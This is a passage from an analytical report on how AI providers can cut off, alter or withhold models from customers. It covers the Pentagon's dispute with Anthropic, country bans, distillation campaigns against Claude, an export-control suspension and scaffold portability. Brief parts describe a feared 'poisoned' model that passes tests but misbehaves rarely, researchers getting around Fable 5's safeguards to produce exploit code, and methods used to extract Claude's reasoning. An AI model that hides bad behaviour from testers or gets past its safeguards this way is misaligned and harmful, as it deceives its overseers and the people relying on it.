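Anthropic has no further role in deploying Claude Gov after supplying it to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Anthropic executives told the California court that a deployed model stays the same and that the company can't access it, alter it or shut it down. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts either. Claude Gov includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't access the scores and the program can't affect the model.

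To change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model, and the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and it changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, Michael's second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" new version and said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern.

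The new argument is harder to dismiss because testers can only check the behaviour they think of checking, and a model could behave well in every test but badly in a rare situation. Claude Fable 5's hidden limits also make it plausible that a provider would secretly weaken some answers. But Anthropic had disclosed that policy and ran the model on its own servers, which is very different from secretly sabotaging a military customer.

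The government did not claim that its own audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Claude with a rival's closed model would not remove the technical risk. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic in particular.

### Three powers over a model

The dispute conflated three powers a provider can have over a customer's use of its model. Who runs the model determines which of these powers the provider keeps.

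| Power | Provider's own servers | A third party's servers | Customer's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits trained into the model | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Contract limits on use | Remain; the provider can look for violations and cut off access | Remain; the provider may be unable to see violations | Remain; the provider normally can't see violations |
| Technical power to change or stop the running model | The provider has it | The host has it; the developer may keep some | The customer has it |

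Limits trained into a model are part of its weights, so they remain wherever the model runs. At a July hearing, the government raised the possibility of undisclosed guardrails inside Claude, according to Lawfare. A contract for "all lawful uses" would not have removed them, because it doesn't change the weights. The customer would have to find such limits by testing and then get a model trained without them.

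The CDC could have avoided the refusals by running the model on its own servers without Anthropic's live classifiers, but only if one of those classifiers caused them. Refusals that came from the model's training would have continued.

The two bans Anthropic insisted on were limits set by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Even if Michael's account of the December meeting is accurate, Anthropic could have refused an exception over the phone but could not have stopped a commander from using the model anyway. It could have sued afterwards or declined to supply anything more.

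Technical control passes to whoever runs the model. If a cloud company or defence contractor runs it, the customer still depends on someone else to keep it running. The developer may also keep some influence through its agreement with the host, as OpenAI does over the retirement of GPT-6.1 Sol on Amazon Bedrock.

A developer can also refuse to supply its next model. Anthropic could do this to the Pentagon without changing the Claude models already in use, much as OpenAI did to Cursor. The military would keep a working model, but that model would gradually fall behind those available to other users. A company can openly refuse to supply an update, without the deception that a "poisoned" update would require.

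### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that section 3252 did not allow the first designation and that the government had violated the Constitution. Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that this covers covert acts, and that a company doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

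Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

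The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the other designation, and whether the 2018 Act allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain. That Act defines the risk more broadly than section 3252, referring to "any person" rather than an adversary. On 25 September, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, ruled for the government, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

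The majority gave the secretary broad discretion to judge that risk, holding that weighing the dangers of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Anthropic can switch off Claude in a military system. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Rao described the technology as a "fundamental black box" at the May hearing. That description would apply equally to a replacement from OpenAI or Google.

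Judge Karen Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic's conduct did not fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Axios reported that at the hearing she saw no evidence of malicious intent and called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach".

Critics of the ruling focus on how far it extends the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took the meaning of key terms from a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes the related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less sure what might make them a risk.

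On 13 October Anthropic asked the same panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

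### Users who had to give up Claude

The government itself took Claude away from people who relied on it, which it had feared Anthropic would do. The federal personnel office blocked access immediately after Trump's order. The health department told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which they would ideally have done before building on the model. By the end of that week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. The agency responsible for nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models.

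The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, more than twice the notice that OpenAI gave Cursor. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition. Evidently the military could not replace Claude immediately, even though it considered Anthropic a threat.

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, but some customers had already begun to leave. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons. Trade groups told the court that their members might have to re-engineer products to keep their military contracts. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the government's actions.

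Contractors also had trouble finding out what the government had banned. Hegseth's announcement covered all business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed such a broad ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an update from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Justice Department said the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for non-military work, or even as a tool for writing military software. After the September ruling, which concerned the other law, lawyers at Blank Rome still advised contractors in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

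A defence manufacturer that follows this advice might tell the contract-review firm to stop using Claude on its documents. The firm would then have to move to another model or lose the client, even though Anthropic would still be willing to serve the firm. Running a copy of Claude on the firm's own servers would not help, because the client objects to the model's developer.

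## Cut-offs by country and bans for misuse or copying

OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their APIs in China, and both have cut off users they say were copying their models. Users who lose an account can't send new requests through it, but they keep every answer the model has already given them and may be able to open another account.

### OpenAI's block on China in 2024

OpenAI did not officially offer its API in China, but many developers there used it anyway. The company had enforced its regional limits only lightly, according to a Chinese newspaper cited in *OpenAI Blocks China, Tests for Human-Level Models, Music Industry Sues AI Startups*. In late June 2024, OpenAI emailed developers that it had noticed their traffic and would block it from 9 July (TechNode, 2024). Lu, in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China*, lists mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the unsupported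 places.

Developers therefore had about two weeks to find another model. They kept their code, prompts and customer data, but some had little product left without OpenAI's models. Radio Free Asia (2024) cited an industry insider who said many Chinese start-ups had simply been repackaging those models.

Chinese AI companies competed for these customers at once. Besides Alibaba, nearly ten developers quickly offered discounted migration, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba, Baidu, Other Chinese AI Firms Rush to Fill Gap*. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* gives the terms of three offers:

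| Company | Free tokens for former OpenAI customers |
|---|---|
| Baidu | 50 million for its Ernie model, plus the equivalent of the customer's OpenAI credits |
| Alibaba Cloud | 22 million for Qwen-plus |
| Zhipu AI | 50 million for GLM-4 and 100 million for the cheaper GLM-4 Air |

At 5,000 tokens per request, 50 million tokens would cover 10,000 requests, enough for the contract-review firm to run its test set many times and then serve its clients for a while without paying. A substitute was therefore on sale almost two weeks before the block began. That doesn't establish how well products worked after the switch, and the companies making the offers were not neutral judges of it.

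After OpenAI closed its API to mainland China and Hong Kong, developers who used servers outside China reported no immediate effect, according to Caixin Global (2024). Microsoft, OpenAI's main business partner, told customers in Hong Kong that they could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, and published a guide for mainland customers on moving to an equivalent service from its Chinese partner, 21Vianet.

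On the day the block began, China's state-run Global Times admitted that the block would hurt developers in the short term. Its article *OpenAI ban expected to spur domestic Chinese LLM development despite short-term impact* (2024) cited observers who expected the block to push Chinese companies towards domestic models.

### Anthropic's ownership rule

A company can get around a location rule by setting up a subsidiary elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025).

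A software firm in Singapore that was 60% owned by a Beijing company would have lost its right to use Claude, even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. If the Beijing company owned 40%, the firm would pass the percentage test, but Anthropic could still exclude it if the Beijing company controlled it in some other way.

Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their leaders prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use Claude for military work or distil it.

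TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called the ban the first public move by a major US AI company to exclude customers because of their foreign owners, and reported that it could affect revenue in the hundreds of millions. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China, which is less accurate because OpenAI had imposed its own block 14 months earlier.

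The rule took effect immediately and could apply to ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Anthropic did not name any customers it had cut off. A subsidiary outside China could presumably switch to another American provider, since none of Anthropic's main rivals had announced a similar rule.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

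On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
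| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, control of a computer, and image understanding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a completed response, which gave DeepSeek worked examples for training a model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well.

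Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It matched technical records to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, and its post contains no reply from the three companies.

Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is an ordinary technique, but accused these companies of using false accounts to get a service it refused to sell them, and of breaking its terms by training competing models on the output. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

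Closing accounts did little to stop the copying. The companies bought access from resellers that ran large numbers of false accounts, and when Anthropic banned one account, another Claude account replaced it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic had no technical means of removing the answers that MiniMax had already collected for training.

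### Alibaba and the September advisory

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven China-based labs of industrial-scale distillation attacks on Claude, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reported a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day and more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

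That is nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February, from about a seventh as many accounts. At its peak rate, Alibaba would have matched DeepSeek's reported total in just over an hour. Anthropic had already excluded companies like Alibaba under its ownership rule, and in February it had described new systems for detecting distillation.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the companies have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

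It is hard to tell from the published figures whether that is right. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these figures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges indicates how much text a company collected, but its model might have been nearly as good without that text.

Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, while R1 was already available in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, which DeepSeek kept updating until December. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes `gpt-oss-20b`, whose weights OpenAI published, so an account ban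 could not have kept Moonshot from using it.

According to the agencies, Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This claim is more troubling for Anthropic because it had launched Fable 5 with a classifier against distillation. The model had been on sale for only about ten weeks when the advisory appeared.

Some copying doesn't require an account. The Hacker News mentions harvested user conversations, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than direct attacks. Anthropic can ban a lab's accounts, but the lab may be buying text that legitimate customers obtained.

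China's government responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale reported.

### Defences that reach other customers

According to Anthropic, distillation involves a huge number of repetitive prompts about a narrow skill. The contract-review firm also sends thousands of such prompts, but from one account, which should help distinguish it from a distillation campaign that uses hundreds of accounts. A legal platform whose clients each have their own account might look more suspicious.

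The three agencies advise providers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the copied answers are less useful. This is similar to the hidden limit on AI development work that Anthropic abandoned in June after two days of protest. The agencies' version would target accounts for suspicious behavior, whatever they ask about, but it would do the same harm to customers flagged by mistake. In February Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make outputs less useful for distillation without degrading the service for legitimate customers.

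In October it added a restriction that applies more widely. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes "preserved thinking", a function that stops users from modifying a conversation's history, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. Some scaffolds shorten or rewrite old messages to save tokens, so developers who never tried to copy anything may have to change their scaffolds. OpenAI has also announced cut-offs over distillation, according to the Japanese report *米当局、中国AI6社が米国製AIを「産業規模で蒸留」と警告* (春夏冬, 2026).

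The US government has done less than its advisory might suggest. According to Zhou, by mid-October it had no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the accused developers of open-weight models on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed organisations. Later that month, members of both parties proposed a bill that would have the government write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass a separate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and to put the labs on the Entity List.

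### What misuse leaves behind

Anthropic's disclosures in September also covered other misuse of Claude in Russian and Chinese campaigns. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that Chinese military researchers used it to write 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan, and to draft anti-torpedo specifications. Anthropic's ban on use from China had evidently not stopped them.

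Closing such an account stops further help, but the finished code runs without Claude. The contract-review agent needs the model for every new contract, and an influence operation that needs fresh posts every day is similarly dependent. For the military researchers, a ban mostly affects later work, such as fixing and extending the tools, which they could do with another model.

The number of tools is a weak measure of the harm, because the tools might not work against real air defences and the researchers might have been able to write them without Claude. It also covers only misuse that Anthropic detected, so the company's reports are poor evidence of how quickly misuse usually leads to a ban.

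### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026 a US export-control order made Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, and it took effect immediately. A provider can see roughly where a request comes from and can ask a company who owns it, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not meant to restrict.

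Customers kept access to all of Anthropic's other models, so most had an immediate, though weaker, substitute. On 26 June the government approved restoring Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

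Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a finding by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and all of them could produce that demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, foreigners could have got the same help from Moonshot, a Chinese company, while the order was in force.

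Anthropic had a stake in this result, and its test covered only what the Amazon researchers had reported. The government's letter did not detail its concern, so officials may have worried about more than the researchers' findings. The service customers got back was also slightly different, because Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. The contract-review firm probably knows which companies its users work for but not their citizenship.

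### The November rule on remote computing

The order was surprising partly because the US government had long taken a relaxed view of remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, as long as they could not download it or receive its code. An API provides much the same kind of access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by lawyers at Wiley, describes this history. In 2009 BIS had also decided that its rules did not cover renting computing power over the internet.

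A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that second exemption. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

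The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres networked to work as one are counted together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

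The new requirement applies to chips, so it matters most to companies that rent them to train or run their own models. A Chinese company that only sends requests to Claude doesn't need to rent chips, and Anthropic's terms remain the main barrier to its access. The rule also removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

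The rule may still affect distillation. Anthropic argued in February that copying a model on a large scale takes advanced chips as well as access to the model. A lab that has collected millions of Claude's answers still has to train its own model on them, and may now find it harder to rent chips abroad to do so.

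## How much of the capability the builder owns

Customers of closed models have lost very different things, and some recovered within days. The table compares the main cases from 2023 to 2026.

| Case | Form of revocation | Notice | Visible to customers | Lost | Kept | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4` moves to a new snapshot, June 2023 | Changed behaviour | 14 days | The switch, but not most of its effects | The fit between prompts, code and model | Code, data and the old snapshot | Immediate for anyone who pinned the old snapshot |
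| OpenAI's block on China, July 2024 | Lost access | About two weeks | Yes | OpenAI's own API | Code, prompts and data | Substitutes were on sale before the block; their quality in use is unknown |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Lost access | Less than a week | Yes | Most capacity for two Claude models | The editor, other models and users' own keys | About six weeks |
| Anthropic's serving faults, August 2025 | Changed behaviour | None | No | The quality of some answers | Everything else | Weeks |
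| Federal agencies using Claude, 2026 | Lost access | None at some agencies, up to 180 days at the Pentagon | Yes | Claude | Data and other suppliers' models | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Weakened answers | A passage in the system card | Not for any given request | Full-strength help with AI development | All other uses | Two days for the secrecy; the restriction stayed |
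| Suspension of Fable 5, June 2026 | Lost access | None | Yes | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's other models | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| Cursor, August to December 2026 | Lost access | 76 days, then an extension | Yes | OpenAI's newest models | Its existing OpenAI models | Probably 68 days or more |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1, due to stop in January 2027 | Retirement | 92 days | Yes | The tuned weights | Training examples | A new training run and a full round of tests |

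The customers in all these cases kept their own code and data. Recovery depended mostly on whether another suitable model was available. Anthropic's customers had no warning of the Fable 5 suspension, but most could move to another Claude model the same day. Windsurf had a few days' warning and offered several other models, but many of its users waited about six weeks for the one they wanted.

### Three meanings of ownership

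Legal ownership covers what a builder can sell, license or stop others from copying. The contract-review firm owns its source code, its lawyers' marked-up clauses and the answers it has received from the model, but the provider's terms restrict the use of those answers to train a competing model.

Practical control is the ability to run, change or move something without anyone's permission. Customers who stored their prompts on OpenAI's platform owned the text, but OpenAI decided how long the platform would serve it. Popular AI points out that instructions, tests and prompts saved as ordinary files are much easier to move to another provider than memory tied to an account or automation built for one platform. Connections between models and tools are partly portable. Many coding agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for these connections, but each agent needs its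 own configuration.

The ability to perform after withdrawal is how well the product works once the original model is gone. A firm can own and control every file in its product and still have nothing to sell after withdrawal, because the files do nothing without a model. The firm can find out how much of the product's performance would remain only by testing it with a different model.

### A measure of retained capability

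A builder can estimate this with four scores on the same test set. The numbers here are invented.

| What the builder tests | Score |
|---|---|
| The product with its original model | 70 |
| The product on the day it switches to a fallback model | 45 |
| The product after the builder retunes it for the fallback | 60 |
| The fallback alone | 40 |

Three differences matter:

- Immediate loss: 70 − 45 = 25
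- Lasting loss: 70 − 60 = 10
- The scaffold's surviving gain: 60 − 40 = 20

On the day of the switch, the scaffold adds only 5 points to what the fallback can do alone. The other 15 points of the gain that survives come from retuning, so the builder gets them only after more work. After retuning, the product keeps 86% of its original score (60 / 70), but 40 of the 60 points come from another company's model, so the percentage overstates how much of the capability the builder owns.

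The lasting loss may come from a weaker fallback model, a scaffold that suits it less well, or both. To separate these causes, the builder also needs the original model's score without the scaffold. If that score was 48, the scaffold used to add 22 points and now adds 20. The weaker model then accounts for 8 points of the lasting loss and the poorer fit for 2. The builder has to record both of the original model's scores while that model is still available.

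An agent can't open a file or run a program without a scaffold, so "alone" can reasonably be taken to mean with a basic, general-purpose scaffold.

### One scaffold on several models

Windsurf and Cursor did not publish scores like these, but researchers have run the same scaffolds on many models. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. On one benchmark, a set of 50 real software problems from GitHub, they used both SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for this kind of work, and a general-purpose scaffold of their own.

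Claude Opus 4.1 solved 54% of the problems with SWE-Agent. Suppose a builder had sold that combination, lost access to Claude, and put another model into the same scaffold:

| Fallback | Score with SWE-Agent | Immediate loss | Score with the general scaffold | SWE-Agent's surviving gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | 0 | 6% | 48 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 8 | 12% | 34 |
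| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 10 | 2% | 42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 24% | 30 | 10% | 14 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 54 | 6% | −6 |

The same scaffold could therefore keep all of its original performance or none of it, depending on the fallback. The scores predate any retuning, so they don't show how much of the loss would last.

The score fell with DeepSeek V3 because the model was much weaker than Opus 4.1, not because the scaffold became less useful. SWE-Agent raised Opus 4.1's score by 12 points over the 42% it got with the general scaffold, and raised DeepSeek V3's by 14.

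The individual scores are rough. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and most scores come from a single run. The general scaffold may also have suited OpenAI's models poorly, which would exaggerate SWE-Agent's gain. OpenAI's o3 solved no problems with the general scaffold, at a model cost of $586, but solved 46% with SWE-Agent.

A specialised scaffold can even make a fallback model perform worse. On a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Opus 4.1 scored 51% with a scaffold designed for the task. With the same scaffold, o4-mini at high effort scored 27%, but it scored 36% with a general scaffold. A builder who had switched to o4-mini would have got better results by switching to the general scaffold too.

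Something similar happened on a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% with a scaffold called Browser-Use. GPT-5 scored 32% with Browser-Use, but 42% with another scaffold, SeeAct. A builder who lost access to Claude could have recovered the full score, but only by replacing the scaffold as well as the model.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how often to expect this kind of reversal. They reanalysed the leaderboard's data, which had grown to 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and estimated how well two scaffolds agree on which models are better. Agreement, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.85 on the research-reproduction benchmark but only 0.15 on the live websites, although the second estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58).

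A builder can't safely pick a fallback from a public ranking that used someone else's scaffold. Testing the candidates in the builder's own product works much better. Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks they studied ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold with very high reliability, between 0.94 and 0.99.

### Moving a tuned scaffold to another model

Other researchers have tuned a scaffold for one model, frozen it, and tried it on others (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; *MemoHarness*; *Harness^2*, 2026; *HarnessCompass*, 2026; *AutoSaddler*, 2026). The gains below compare the tuned scaffold with a plainer one on the same model.

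| Source | Tuned for | Moved to | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | 9.8 on average |
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GLM-5 | 17.3 |
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.6 |
| *Harness^2*, coding tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 |
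| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6 |

All of these results are positive, but the research teams were testing their own methods, and some of the plainer scaffolds were very basic. The plainer scaffold in *HarnessCompass* gave the model little more than a command line, and almost any competent engineering would improve on that, whatever the model.

A tuned scaffold's gain can also shrink when the tasks change, even if the model stays the same. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tuned scaffolds on Python problems with four existing methods. The method that did best on new Python problems beat the untuned scaffold by 5.2 points there, but by only 1.2 on a later set mostly in other programming languages. The paper's own method held up better, with gains of 2.8 to 10.3 points on the later set.

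A scaffold can contain both fixes for errors that many models make and workarounds for one model's quirks. The fixes should carry over to a new model better than the workarounds, and this difference may explain much of the variation in the table.

Retuning for the new model should recover some of what doesn't carry over. In one comparison in *ExpHarness* (2026), scaffolds transferred from another model did worse than ones tuned for the model in use. That gap corresponds to the 15 points between 45 and 60 in the invented example, though the experiment also changed the type of model.

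Prompts are similarly unpredictable when moved between models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), researchers tuned prompts for chess puzzles on seven models and then swapped the prompts. The prompt tuned for a model called Jev improved all seven other models it was tried on. The prompt tuned for Flash Lite gave its own model the largest gain of all but made five others worse.

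*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts tuned for one model lowered other models' accuracy by 1.4% on average in a test of whether one statement follows from another, and changed about one answer in ten. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek V3 usually helped GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 too, though generally by less, and a few prompts did worse than the untuned originals.

### A live product that changed models

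Laboratory tests leave out most of what makes migration difficult for a business. Verint, a customer-service software company, has described moving a live product off Claude 3 Haiku before the model was retired. The product answers questions from company documents, mostly for call-centre staff, and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Retirements force such a move roughly every 12 months, according to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026).

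Verint tried eleven replacements that had passed its checks on privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability. It rejected OpenAI's two open-weight models because they could not reliably produce the XML format that the product's software reads. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, had the same problem until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

The team then compared correct answers with the old model's, using Verint's own test questions and a public set called HotpotQA.

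| Replacement | Change on Verint's questions | Change on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.8 points | +8.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | −9.3 | −1.3 |

Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files. In Verint's own tests, the product was better and cheaper to run after the migration, so there was no lasting loss.

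The old prompt also carried over well. The team rewrote it for Nova 2 Lite by hand, with an Amazon tool, and with an automatic optimiser, but none of the new versions was clearly better on both test sets. One optimised prompt raised accuracy on Verint's questions by 8 points, partly by making the model decline to answer more often, but did no better on HotpotQA.

This is the best evidence that a real product can keep working after it loses its model, but the circumstances were favourable. Claude 3 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and by 2026 many newer models could outperform it. Verint also had time to choose a replacement. A builder who suddenly loses the best model available has to switch to a weaker one. A product that plans long tasks may also depend on its model more than one that answers questions from documents.

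### Rented capability and lasting assets

Popular AI describes the model inside a product like Cursor as rented. The GitHub results support this. A builder who replaced Opus 4.1 with DeepSeek V3 would have lost more than half of the product's score, even if the rest of the product stayed the same.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the opposing view that a good scaffold is an asset that can outlast any one model. Popular AI also recommends building with models as replaceable parts. Some scaffolds help most models, and Verint kept nearly all of its product. But a scaffold's value depends on the model it runs on, and SWE-Agent had no value for DeepSeek R1.

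Some parts of a scaffold last longer than others. The contract firm's test set, its clients' standard positions and the code that opens and searches documents should be useful with almost any model. A paragraph in the prompt that stops one version of Claude from overlooking footnotes may be useless or harmful with another model.

A scaffold can also lose value even if the provider withdraws nothing. In *Harness^2*, the tuned scaffold added 17.3 points to GLM-5's coding score but only 2.6 to Opus 4.8's. Opus may have had less room to improve, but stronger models may also need less help. If so, each new generation of models makes part of the builder's work unnecessary.

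The builder is best described as owning a method for improving a model while renting the model itself. In the invented example, the method adds 20 of the final 60 points, as long as some company still supplies a model that provides the other 40.

### Several suppliers

If a builder has already tuned the product for a second model, the product's performance falls from 70 to 60 on the day of a cut-off, instead of to 45. This avoids the most damaging period, when the product is at its worst and the builder is under pressure to fix it.

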